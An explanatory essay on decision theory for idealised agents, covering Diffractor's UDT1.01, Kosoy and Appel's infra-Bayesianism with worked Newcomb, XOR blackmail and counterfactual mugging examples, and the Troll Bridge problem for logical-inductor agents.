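Diffractor's Surprise Game shows why this is less reckless than it seems. You can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which gives you 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. If you fight with probability p, the monster is also prepared with probability p, so your average reward is 0.5 + 0.5p − p². This is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 9/16. If you always fought, you would get nothing.

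UDT1.01 fights whenever its estimate of p is below 1/4 and plays safe whenever the estimate is above 1/4. If it predicts itself well, the estimate eventually stays close to 1/4 and it fights about a quarter of the time, like Garrabrant's program that goes left or right.

The main result covers ways of thinking as well as actions. Suppose that in each plannable situation the agent draws an algorithm at random from some mixture and runs it on whatever unplanned information comes in. Diffractor states that, for any such mixture and any one situation, adding a little UDT1.01 to the mixture in that situation does at least as well as adding the same small amount of any other algorithm. Since this includes the algorithms already in the mixture, adding a small enough amount of UDT1.01 also can't make things worse. An agent that keeps making the best small improvement will therefore end up running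 only UDT1.01.

The result doesn't show that this agent has the best policy. It compares only small changes in one situation at a time, and a policy that changes the agent's behaviour in many situations at once could be much better. For instance, in the game where an agent and an opponent with the same policy score more if both choose A than if both choose B, an agent that believes it nearly always chooses B will keep choosing B.

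Diffractor accepts this limitation, hoping that a search over a very large space of policies will seldom get badly stuck, just as gradient methods rarely do when training neural networks. Nothing guarantees this in either case.

The result also measures improvement by the agent's own beliefs. The proof assumes finitely many possible observations and actions. After each history, the agent has an epistemic state made up of its estimates of expected utility, its guesses about its own policy, and its views on what its actions influence. Nothing else in the setting determines how the environment actually responds, so if the estimates are wrong, the agent may be making things worse while believing that each step is an improvement.

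Diffractor calls the assumptions that the proof needs "concerningly strong", and put off a full discussion of them until later in the series.

### How much of the plan appeared

Diffractor planned a sequence of ten posts and published the first in spring 2024. The sequence's page on the Alignment Forum, a web forum for AI alignment research, lists five. The algorithm was due in the eighth, so readers have a description of the rule and a statement of the result, but no full definition.

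There is also no working version with a logical inductor. Diffractor reports that simply plugging an inductor into UDT1.01 leads to several problems. One is that the agent needs sensible beliefs about exponentially many possible situations, far too many for an inductor to assign probabilities to one by one. The fifth post addresses this problem with early beliefs that the agent can query later, but Diffractor says the method wasn't quite enough.

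The series appears to be unfinished. The closest related work is Demski's *Understanding Trust*, which is about when an agent has reason to trust its successors, whether its own later selves or other agents. It treats a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if the theory recommends switching to a different one. UDT1.01 is meant to avoid this inconsistency by giving past selves influence over each decision, so that they have less reason to constrain the agent in advance.

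## Planning for the worst case over a set of environments

An agent using UDT1.01 needs to estimate how its behaviour in one situation affects every other. It can't get these estimates from a complete model of a predictor, because a predictor that simulates the agent is more complicated than the agent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, start from this limitation. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis may describe one part of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent plans for the worst case in the open part. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) presents the theory as a new approach to learning that also leads to a form of updateless decision theory.

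### Hypotheses that leave things open

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything that could happen. If one of them is true, the agent's predictions converge on what actually happens. If none is, there is no such guarantee. Suppose the world consists of two bits, and the agent gives some probability to 00, 01 and 10 but none to 11. If the world is 11 and the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second bit is 0.

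A longer list doesn't remove the problem, because the agent has to be able to compute every hypothesis on it. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesian agents in effect hold a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. For any beliefs about a string of bits, there is a string they predict badly, in which each bit is 1 if the beliefs gave 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. An environment can produce such a string if it has more computing power than the agent.

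The simplest hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its own limits) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). For a single coin, a credal set is an interval, such as a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.45. For an endless string of bits, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that make this certain. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, even one that no program could compute. If the agent averaged over the set, it would assign a definite probability to every odd-numbered bit and take bets at those odds.

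Credal sets come from imprecise probability, an older field that economists also use. Kosoy and Appel brought them into reinforcement learning theory and generalised them, for reasons that become clear only when the agent has to update.

### Judging a policy by its worst environment

An agent with a set of possible environments and no probabilities over them can't calculate a single expected reward. Infra-Bayesianism gives each policy the lowest expected reward it has in any environment in the set, and chooses the policy for which this number is highest:

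choose π to maximise the minimum, over environments e in the set, of E[reward | π, e].

If a coin's probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45, then in the worst case a ticket that pays $10 on heads is worth $3, and a ticket that pays $10 on tails is worth $5.50. The two tickets together are worth $10, since one of them must win. That is $1.50 more than the sum of their separate values, so planning for the worst case rewards hedging. Worst-case expected value is concave, meaning that a mixture of bets is worth at least the average of their separate values, whereas ordinary expected value is linear, meaning that a bundle of bets is worth exactly the sum of their separate values.

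The rule is less paranoid than it sounds, because the worst case is the environment in the set with the lowest expected reward, and a disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. One reader of the 2020 post objected that in the worst case he might have a stroke in the next few seconds, and he didn't choose his policies on that basis. But a hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent also has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and it scores a policy by averaging its worst-case expected reward over them.

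With this averaging, a hypothesis does not affect the agent's choice if its worst case is the same for every policy. Suppose the agent gives 95% to a hypothesis under which two policies are worth 0.6 and 0.5, and 5% to "anything might happen, including a meteor". The worst case under the second hypothesis is 0 for both policies. The policies score 0.57 and 0.475, so the agent chooses the first, as it would without the second hypothesis.

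A hypothesis on which a particular action prevents disaster doesn't cancel out in this way. Another reader imagined an agent that runs data from a poorly understood physics experiment through an insecure computer, assumes that the computer now hosts a hostile superintelligence, and blows up the laboratory. An agent that is completely uncertain about the experiment might do that. An agent with a prior over hypotheses would multiply the probability that things are normal by what it would lose by blowing up the laboratory, and compare the result with the probability of the hostile case multiplied by what it would gain. If those probabilities are 95% and 5%, it leaves the laboratory alone unless the gain is more than 19 times the loss. The decision therefore depends heavily on the prior, as it does for a Bayesian.

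Kosoy and Appel prefer the worst case to the best case because it gives a guarantee. If the agent's hypotheses, which are sets of environments, form a learnable class and one of them contains the true environment, then in the long run the agent gets at least the reward that this set guarantees, without having to find out which member is the true one. Planning for the best case gives no comparable guarantee, since the true environment may be much worse than the best one in the set.

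### How a set of environments can stand in for a predictor

An ordinary environment in reinforcement learning receives an action and returns an observation. It can't respond to what the agent would have done in some other situation, so an ordinary learner can't represent the hypothesis that a predictor knows its policy. But when an agent scores each policy by its worst environment in a set, the worst environment can depend on the policy. Kosoy and Appel use this dependence to model a predictor as a set of ordinary environments, none of which predicts anything.

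Fixing the predictor's forecast to a particular policy turns the decision problem into an ordinary environment, because the forecast no longer depends on the agent. Doing this for each policy the agent could follow gives a set of environments, which is the agent's hypothesis. In Newcomb's problem, the set contains two environments, one in which the opaque box is full and one in which it is empty.

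This isn't enough by itself. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the box could be empty, so the worst case is $0. Taking both boxes always gets at least $1,000, so the agent would take both. This happens because the set allows the predictor to be mistaken. Kosoy and Appel therefore add a rule that sends the agent to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward, if its action ever contradicts the forecast.

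| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A cell with infinite reward is never the minimum, so only correct forecasts count, and the agent takes one box. The agent will never find evidence against the odd hypothesis that a wrong forecast brings infinite reward, because a perfect predictor is never wrong. This hypothesis resembles the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. Both work even though the situations they describe never occur.

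The infinite version needs deterministic policies. If the agent could toss a coin to choose between one box and two, it would contradict the environment's forecast half the time, whichever forecast that was. Both environments would then have an infinite expected reward, and tossing the coin would look better than anything else. So Kosoy and Appel let the agent choose only among policies that fix every action, and treat the coin as part of the environment. The agent can take the action "toss the coin" and respond to the result, but it can't assume that the coin is fair or that nobody can predict how it lands. This suits problems such as Death in Damascus, where an agent may not have a coin.

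Diffractor and Vanessa also describe a milder Nirvana, which gives the agent the highest ordinary reward from then on. This version is mathematically cleaner and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems, because a finite reward doesn't always outweigh the agent's loss from a false forecast.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

The agent could choose its whole policy at the start and follow it without ever updating. If it instead plans as it goes, it needs a way to update its set of distributions. Conditioning each distribution on what the agent has seen is the obvious method, but it can lead the agent to prefer actions that conflict with its earlier plan.

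Diffractor and Vanessa use a fair coin to illustrate the problem. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it gets 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads" if the coin lands heads, and 0.5 for either word if the coin lands tails. The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

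| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. If it lands heads, conditioning on that leaves the agent as unsure between the two environments as before, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Saying "heads" earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and saying "tails" earns the reverse. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

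Conditioning leaves out how the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails. That branch was going well in COPY, so the agent could accept a bad result on heads, but it was going less well in REVERSE HEADS. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution with a pair (λμ, b), which they call an affine measure and use to evaluate what the agent might do next. Here μ is a probability distribution over what is still to come, λ is the probability that this environment gave to what the agent has seen, and b is the expected reward from the branches that didn't happen, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent expects a reward of r from here on, the pair evaluates to λr + b.

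In the example, λ is 0.5 for both environments. On tails the agent would have said "tails", which earns 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, with a worst case of 0.25. Saying "tails" gives 0.5 and 0.75, with a worst case of 0.5. These values match the first two rows of the table, so the later self agrees with the plan.

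This holds in general. Suppose two policies differ only after a certain observation. In each environment, a policy's expected reward is the sum of what it earns in other branches, which is the same for both policies, and what it earns after the observation. Updating stores the first part as b. The sum doesn't change, so neither does the minimum over environments, and the later self ranks the two policies exactly as the earlier self did. adamShimi's introduction describes this as updating without throwing away useful information.

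The agent needs both λ and b. Suppose environment A gave the agent's observation a probability of 0.5 and environment B gave it 0.01. Action x would now yield 0.4 in A and 0 in B, and action y would yield 0.2 in A and 1 in B. An agent that kept λ but dropped b would score x at 0.2 in A and 0 in B, and y at 0.1 and 0.01. B would be the worst case for both actions, so the agent would choose y, even though B made its observation fifty times less likely than A did. Now suppose that in both environments the other branches would have yielded 0.5 on average, so that b is 0.25 for A and 0.495 for B. Adding b raises the scores to 0.45 and 0.495 for x, and 0.35 and 0.505 for y. A is now the worst case for both actions, so the agent chooses x.

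After this step the agent shifts and rescales all its evaluators together, so that its scores again run from 0 to 1. It subtracts the score it would get if the rest of the future were worth 0, then divides by the difference between that score and the one it would get if the rest were worth 1. In the coin example these scores are 0.25 and 0.75, so it subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5. The difference has the same role as the probability of the evidence in Bayes' theorem. When the agent combines several hypotheses, it weights each by this difference, so a hypothesis drops out if the rest of the future can no longer affect the score under it. With a single ordinary distribution there is only one b, which the shift removes, leaving ordinary conditioning.

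Unlike a Bayesian's beliefs, these evaluators depend on what the agent wants, because b is an amount of reward. Two agents with the same prior and observations but different goals will end up with different sets. The evaluators also depend on the agent's plans for branches that didn't happen. If the agent had intended to say "heads" when the coin landed tails, b would be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, and saying "heads" now would be better than saying "tails" (0.25 against 0). A real agent won't know its whole policy, so it can't follow the rule exactly.

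One reader asked why an agent should defer to its earlier self. He changed REVERSE HEADS so that saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1. The best plan is still always to say "tails", but an agent that has seen heads and conditions each environment separately now prefers "heads", with a worst case of 0.1 against 0. The reader thought "heads" looked like the better choice. The reply was that the same question applies to Bayes' theorem, which also ties present beliefs to past ones. Guarantees about learning are judged from the starting point, so an algorithm meant to satisfy them should stay consistent with it. An agent that has reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning would need a different rule.

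The rule also gives the updateless answer in counterfactual mugging. With Nesov's payoffs, the hypothesis contains one environment in which Omega forecasts that you pay and one in which it forecasts that you refuse. When the coin lands tails and Omega asks for $100, λ is 0.5 in both environments. In the first, b is $5,000, half of the $10,000 you would have received on heads, and in the second b is zero. Paying gives $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 in the first environment and infinite reward in the second, because it contradicts the forecast. Refusing gives infinite reward in the first, for the same reason, and nothing in the second. The worst case is $4,950 if you pay and $0 if you refuse, so you pay. UDT1.01 gets the same $5,000 by consulting a past self, while here it is already stored in b.

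### A failed prediction as missing probability

Kosoy told Filan that infinite reward began as an ad hoc idea. She and Appel then noticed that it follows automatically if a hypothesis may contain an empty set of distributions. An empty set describes something impossible. The agent takes a minimum over the set, and by convention the minimum over an empty set is infinite.

Brittany Gelb develops this version in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a series of posts that Kosoy and Appel now recommend in place of their own introduction. Gelb uses losses between 0 and 1, so the agent tries to minimize loss and the worst case is a maximum. Her basic object is a contribution, which is like a probability distribution whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. If a contribution gives 0.3 to heads and 0.5 to tails, the missing 0.2 is the probability of a logical contradiction. Missing probability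 adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome, which is in effect the milder, finite Nirvana.

A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the zero contribution, which assigns 0 to everything, and every contribution smaller than some member of the set. Including these smaller contributions does not change the maximum expected loss, because a smaller contribution never has a higher expected loss. A set containing only the zero contribution represents a contradiction.

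Gelb then describes a decision problem as a supra-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model in which the world moves between states that the agent can't see directly. In a supra-POMDP, each move has a supracontribution instead of a single distribution. For a problem with a perfect predictor, a state consists of a predicted policy and the observations so far, and the process works as follows:

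1. At the start of a round, the predicted policy can be anything.
2. If the agent's action agrees with the predicted policy, the next observation has the probabilities that the problem specifies for that policy.
3. If the action contradicts the predicted policy, the move leads to the zero contribution, and the process ends.
4. When the round is over, the next one starts with a new predicted policy, which can again be anything.

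A policy's loss is the highest of its expected losses under the possible predictions. The table gives the results for three problems, each with two policies and therefore two possible predictions.

| Problem and policy | Loss if the prediction is right | Loss if it is wrong | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: take one box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomb: take both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR blackmail: refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
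| XOR blackmail: accept | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Counterfactual mugging: pay | 0.5 | about 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging: refuse | about 0.990 | 0 | about 0.990 |

In Newcomb's problem, Gelb sets the loss at 0 for getting $1,000,000 and 1 for getting $1,000. A wrong prediction ends the process as soon as the agent acts, so it always contributes a loss of 0. The other two problems are more complicated because an agent can go through a round without a chance to contradict the predictor.

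Gelb's version of XOR blackmail replaces Omega with a blackmailer who demands $1,000, and termite damage is $1 million. As before, the chance of termites is 1%, and the agent receives the letter if it has termites or will pay, but not both. The loss is 1 for termites and 0.001 for paying.

If the blackmailer correctly predicts that an agent will accept, the agent gets the letter and pays 99% of the time, and has termites but no letter the other 1%. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refusal, then 99% of the time there are no termites and no letter, and the loss is 0. In the other 1%, the agent gets the letter and pays, which is a contradiction and also adds no loss.

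If the blackmailer correctly predicts that the agent will refuse, he sends the letter only when it has termites, and the expected loss is 0.01. If he wrongly expects it to pay, he sends the letter 99% of the time, and each refusal contradicts his prediction. In the remaining 1%, the agent has termites but gets no letter, so it never contradicts the prediction, and the expected loss is again 0.01. Refusing is therefore better by 0.00099, with an expected cost of $10,000 compared with $10,990 for paying.

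For counterfactual mugging, the loss is 0 for gaining $10,000, 1 for losing $100, and 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990, for breaking even. An agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 if Omega predicts it correctly. If Omega wrongly predicts a refusal, the agent gets nothing on heads, which contributes 0.5 × 0.990, or about 0.495, and pays on tails, which contradicts the prediction and contributes 0. The worst case for this agent is therefore a correct prediction, but only by about 0.005. An agent that refuses has a loss of about 0.990 if Omega predicts it correctly. If Omega wrongly predicts payment, the loss is 0, because the agent receives $10,000 on heads and contradicts the prediction on tails.

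The narrow margin depends on the coin being fair. Suppose Omega asks for money only 10% of the time. A paying agent would lose 0.1 if Omega predicted correctly, but 0.9 × 0.990, or about 0.89, if Omega predicted wrongly, because the agent would rarely get the chance to contradict the prediction. In a single round, the worst case would therefore be a wrong prediction. The agent would still pay, since refusing has a loss of 0.990, but it would greatly overestimate its loss. Infinite reward would avoid this problem, because even a 10% chance of it rules out a false prediction as the worst case. With Gelb's finite version, repetition solves the problem, because a contradiction ends the process and prevents all later losses. Over a long series, the worst case is therefore an Omega that predicts correctly until about the last twenty rounds, and the average loss approaches 0.1.

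### Whether this is evidential decision theory in disguise

Evidential decision theory judges actions by what they are evidence for. An agent that follows it will take one box if it is certain that Omega never errs, because taking one box is then conclusive evidence that the box contains a million dollars. A reader of an introduction to infra-Bayesianism suggested that the Nirvana device only hides this reasoning, since ruling out false predictions looks the same as giving them a probability of zero.

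Evidential and infra-Bayesian agents reason alike in Newcomb's problem, but they differ once they have observed something. In counterfactual mugging, an evidential agent refuses to pay after seeing the coin land tails, because its calculation leaves out the $5,000 that an infra-Bayesian agent keeps in b.

XOR blackmail separates them in the opposite direction, with the evidential agent paying when it shouldn't. Once the letter has arrived, paying is excellent news, because it means that there are no termites. The evidential agent compares a loss of 0.001 with a loss of 1 and pays. An infra-Bayesian agent with the same letter has two evaluators, which in terms of losses are:

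- **If the blackmailer expected it to pay:** λ is 0.99, and b is 0.01, for the branch with termites and no letter.
- **If he expected it to refuse:** λ is 0.01, and b is 0, for the branch with neither termites nor a letter.

Paying gives a loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099 under the first evaluator and 0 under the second. Refusing gives a loss of 0.01 under both, which is the smaller worst case, so the agent refuses, as it would have planned to before the letter came. If the prediction was a refusal, termites are certain, but the loss of 1 is weighted by only 0.01 because λ reflects how unlikely this letter was.

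The objection is stronger against a different comparison. An evidential agent could choose a whole policy before seeing anything, by asking how good the news would be that it follows each one. It would then get all three problems right, with the same numbers as in the column for correct predictions. This is expected for a single problem that responds to the agent's policy, because Kosoy and Appel prove that the version with infinite reward chooses the policy that an updateless agent would choose if it knew exactly how the problem worked.

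Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent have such a hypothesis without assigning a probability to each forecast or modelling how the predictor makes them. The hypothesis is a set of environments that respond to actions, like those of any reinforcement learner, so the agent can include it in a prior with other hypotheses and weigh them against each other as evidence comes in. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy said that nobody had previously given updateless decision theory a formal mathematical definition.

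Gelb therefore treats each problem as one that the agent meets repeatedly. If the agent's prior includes the right supra-POMDP, the agent can have low regret only if it learns to take one box, refuse the blackmailer and pay Omega. This result carries over to the original problem if that problem satisfies pseudocausality. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a perfect predictor may not satisfy it. When Kosoy and Appel worked through such problems in 2020, they gave the agent the right hypothesis from the start, which they admitted was cheating in a sense. They were much more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior could learn which problem it was facing.

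## Whether trying out whole policies leads to true beliefs

An agent that explores whole policies learns what each one is worth only if the environment responds the same way to a policy the agent is trying out as to one it has settled on. This condition fails in Troll Bridge, the problem on which Demski, writing as abramdemski in 2017, expected policy selection to fail.

The ideas behind the problem came mainly from Sam Eisenstat. In each round, an agent can cross a bridge or stay. A troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses as an exploration step. The agent earns 5 for staying, 10 for crossing safely, and 0 if the bridge blows up.

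### A bad prior that confirms itself

Suppose early prices value crossing at near 0. The agent chooses a policy of staying and earns 5 a round. Occasionally it explores a policy of crossing and gets blown up, just as it expected. Exploration bankrupts the rich trader in the 5-and-10 problem, but here that trader wins its bet every time the agent explores. Exploring more often or exploring whole policies doesn't help, because the troll responds to why the agent is following a policy.

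A good prior is also self-confirming. Suppose the agent starts out crossing, explores in 1% of rounds, and crosses in half of those. About one crossing in 200 ends in an explosion, so crossing earns about 9.95 on average, and the agent keeps crossing.

Demski's full write-up, *Troll Bridge* (2019), locates the real problem in agents that reason logically about themselves as well as learning from reward, rather than in this dependence on the prior. Those agents refuse to cross regardless of their initial beliefs. An agent that learns from reward alone is reacting sensibly when it stops trying something that has gone badly every time, and a more optimistic one would get across.

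### The proof

Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses in problem n, it gets 0". The 2017 post sketches an argument along these lines:

1. Suppose that by day f(n), when the agent chooses its policy, the theorem-prover has published a proof of C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if it is exploring or if the early prices favoured a policy of crossing.
4. If n is large enough, a market that has seen a proof of C values crossing at about 0, which is less than the 5 for staying. So the early prices didn't favour crossing.
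5. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
6. So, for large n, if there is a proof of C, then C is true.
7. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove step 6. By Löb's theorem, which also produced the bad choice in the 5-and-10 problem, it can then prove C.
8. Once the early market has this proof, it values crossing at about 0, and the agent stays put except when it explores.

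Step 4 needs the market's beliefs to be nearly consistent, and the agent can tell whether they are by checking its own prices.

The argument makes no assumption about the agent's starting beliefs. An agent may cross safely for a very long time, earning 10 in nearly every round, and then find the proof and stop crossing. Its record of safe crossings doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the rounds after the market has had time to find it. In those rounds C is true because the agent crosses only when it explores. Demski says the same happens to an inductor agent that explores single actions, though he omits the details.

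### Why choosing earlier doesn't help

A slower-growing f gives the early market less time to find the proof. Suppose the market finds it on day 50. If f is the base-2 logarithm of the base-2 logarithm, the agent doesn't stop crossing until problem 2^(2^50), a number with about 339 trillion digits. But any f that grows without bound eventually reaches 50, so the agent does eventually stop.

In counterfactual mugging, a slowly growing f can help forever, because later problems can use digits that are harder to compute. In Troll Bridge, however, a single general argument covers every large n, so the market only has to find it once. An agent could avoid the proof permanently if f stopped growing at 49, but it would then choose all its policies using the beliefs of a market that had run for only 49 days.

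### Is the agent right to refuse?

In the 2019 version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", and what counts as dumb depends on the kind of agent. If the agent acts only on proofs, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses and the agent's axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. The payoff is 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying and −10 for an explosion. The agent proves that crossing would lead to a payoff of −10, so it stays.

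One commenter thought this reasoning was sane. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea, which would mean it had proved its own axioms consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only inconsistent axioms allow that, so if the agent crosses, the bridge will blow up. Demski accepts that this agent can't cross, since it can never prove that the bridge is safe. But he thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

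Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* had already identified the faulty step in a version of the example without the troll. The agent takes action 1 only if it proves that doing so earns 10. The argument supposes that the agent took action 1 and infers that its search for a proof succeeded. This inference is valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause. When we ask what would happen if someone acted differently, we normally hold the causes of the act fixed and follow only its effects.

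The refusal to cross is harder to justify in Demski's version, where the agent uses probabilities. This agent takes any action to which it gives probability zero (a form of the chicken rule), and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero. With a reward of 10 for a safe crossing and −10 for an explosion, an agent that weighed the risk would cross whenever it thought an explosion less likely than not. But Demski's agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so it gives the explosion probability 1. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion reduced its reward by only a millionth of a point. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) reaches the same result with an omniscient troll, and notes that the refusal doesn't depend on the agent's priors.

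Several readers thought that an agent 99% sure of its own logic would take the chance. Demski answered that even an uncertain agent accepts a proof, so its 99% drops to zero once it sees one. Another reader pointed out that an agent with limited computing power may never find the proof. Demski agreed that this complicates matters, but a version of Löb's theorem covers bounded proof searches, and he thought the argument would still work under some extra assumptions.

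Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that poor players botch a mate in four, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. The player is treating the move as evidence of incompetence while still working out whether the move is any good. In reply to a commenter, Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect more bad moves after a move that you have separate grounds for thinking bad. It is crazy only if those later mistakes are your whole reason for calling the move bad. He could imagine judging the agent that needs proofs to be sane by this standard, but he thought the probabilistic agent was completely wrong, since it could have crossed as a calculated risk. An agent using policy selection also compares expected rewards, so it can't be defended that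 way either. Its reasoning leaves it with 5 a round forever, when it could have had 10.

### Weakening the link between proof and belief

Paul Christiano doubted the 2017 proof and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money really wanted to cross. Demski thought this trader would lose all its money if prices jump to 100% as soon as the prover publishes something, but he agreed that someone should check. Appel did so in *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018).

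A standard inductor limits each trader's purchases by how much the trader could lose. A trader who buys shares in a proved sentence can't lose, so nothing limits the purchase. Once a proof appears, even a trader with almost no money can buy enough shares to outweigh all the others. Step 4 requires this, so standard inductors may well end up refusing to cross.

In the same way, a proof that taking the $10 yields $10 defeats the rich trader in the simplest 5-and-10 problem. Appel says this invalidates the argument that different inductors may settle on different amounts, but he suspects that a suitable ordering of the proofs could make any inductor settle on either amount.

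Appel's fix is to limit how many shares a trader can move in a day, based on how much money it is sure to have left. Suppose a successful crossing is worth 1, an explosion 0 and staying 0.5. Appel adds a rich trader called the enforcer, which buys bets on a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. This keeps the expected reward for crossing above 0.505 and the estimate for staying below it, so the agent crosses. Each bet the enforcer buys for about 51 cents pays $1 unless the agent was exploring, so the enforcer gets richer at the seller's expense. Even if a proof of disaster appeared, the other traders couldn't move the price far enough. Step 4 then fails, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the proof never appears.

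Appel calls the solution "horribly hacky". It assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market faster than news of safe crossings. It also relies on an unproved claim that a trader making losing bets against a much richer one will almost certainly never catch up. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, since a trader whose bets grow very quickly could exploit the gap between what the prover has proved and the market's beliefs. Appel argues that it still has all the good properties in "Logical Induction". But the enforcer has to start with the right opinion and enough money. An equally rich trader with the opposite opinion would be just as secure, because the agent would then cross only when exploring. The outcome again depends on the agent's prior, which is at least better than certain refusal.

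In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski objects that this kind of looseness is unprincipled. By the usual standards for beliefs, a market that responds more fully to proofs is better, because it leaves traders less free money to collect. Improving the beliefs this way makes the decisions worse, and nobody has given a reason to stop at the point where the agent can still cross.

### Not finishing the thought

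A commenter on "Troll Bridge" proposed that the agent notice when a line of thought is becoming harmful and abandon it, or return to its earlier beliefs if it has already gone too far. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs are still unreliable. If the agent wrongly decided that some kind of thinking was harmful, it would have no way to discover the mistake.

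After going back, the agent may be able to infer what it has forgotten from the fact that it is now thinking along a different path. Forgetting also doesn't always undo the damage. Suppose Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only for agents that have realised this is the rule. An agent that realises it and then erases the thought no longer knows which action to take, and Omega still punishes it if it picks a wrong one.

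### Separating "if I did" from "given that I do"

Demski proposes giving the agent two estimates for each action. The first is the ordinary conditional expectation, the expected reward given that the agent takes the action. The second is a counterfactual expectation, an estimate of what would happen if the agent took the action. The agent uses the second estimate to make its decisions and doesn't calculate it from the first.

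Suppose there were a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. The conditional expectation of crossing would have to fall, but the counterfactual one could stay high. The agent might then cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would let it pass. A proof of disaster would therefore no longer imply disaster, so Löb's theorem could not be used to derive such a proof. Without the proof, the conditional expectation also stays high, and the two estimates agree in practice. Demski wants them to agree, because he argues that someone could construct a set of bets that an agent is certain to lose if its estimates differ. The troll could instead punish agents whose two estimates differ, but then it would punish everyone who doesn't reason like an evidential decision theorist. The evidential decision theorist doesn't cross either, so no agent could cross, and failing to cross would not be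 a mistake.

This was only a plan. The simplest version has no chicken rule or exploration step, so the agent experiments only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up. This is safer, but one can prove less about the agent's learning. It also seems to go wrong in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the small box holds $1, and the large box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. An agent that starts out believing that its choice doesn't affect the contents takes only the large box as an experiment, gets $10, and concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It never sees what taking both would have yielded, and a trader who correctly bet on $1 loses money.

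Demski considers replacing these estimates with bets that the market refunds if the agent doesn't take the action. Ordinary conditional bets are refunded this way, but they consist of separate trades whose prices have to respond to a proof of disaster. He would need a single contract whose price doesn't have to, which he hadn't managed to construct. An agent using it would probably need the chicken rule as well, though he thinks the agent could then still cross for a good reason.

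He also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically will be vulnerable to arguments like this one.

### Agents that plan for the worst case

Whether the same argument applies to infra-Bayesian agents is an open question. The proof assumes that the agent "respects logic", meaning it gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved and 0 to whatever it has refuted. Demski wrote in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism doesn't do this and that it wasn't clear how to make it do so. Infra-Bayesian agents also have no separate exploration step for a troll to punish, since they experiment when their plan makes it worthwhile.

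Kosoy asked Demski for an example in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it didn't respect logic. Demski said he wasn't claiming that there was one. He found it quite plausible that such agents would handle Troll Bridge perfectly well, by eventually discarding any hypothesis that fails it, but he thought this wouldn't explain what the correct reasoning is. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, and said she didn't know what would result.

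## How early to fix the policy

In Troll Bridge, committing earlier only postpones the problem, but with a logical coin, whether the agent pays depends on when it commits. An agent that uses policy selection chooses a policy using an inductor's prices from step f(n) and applies it to the prices from step n, so its choice of f determines when it commits.

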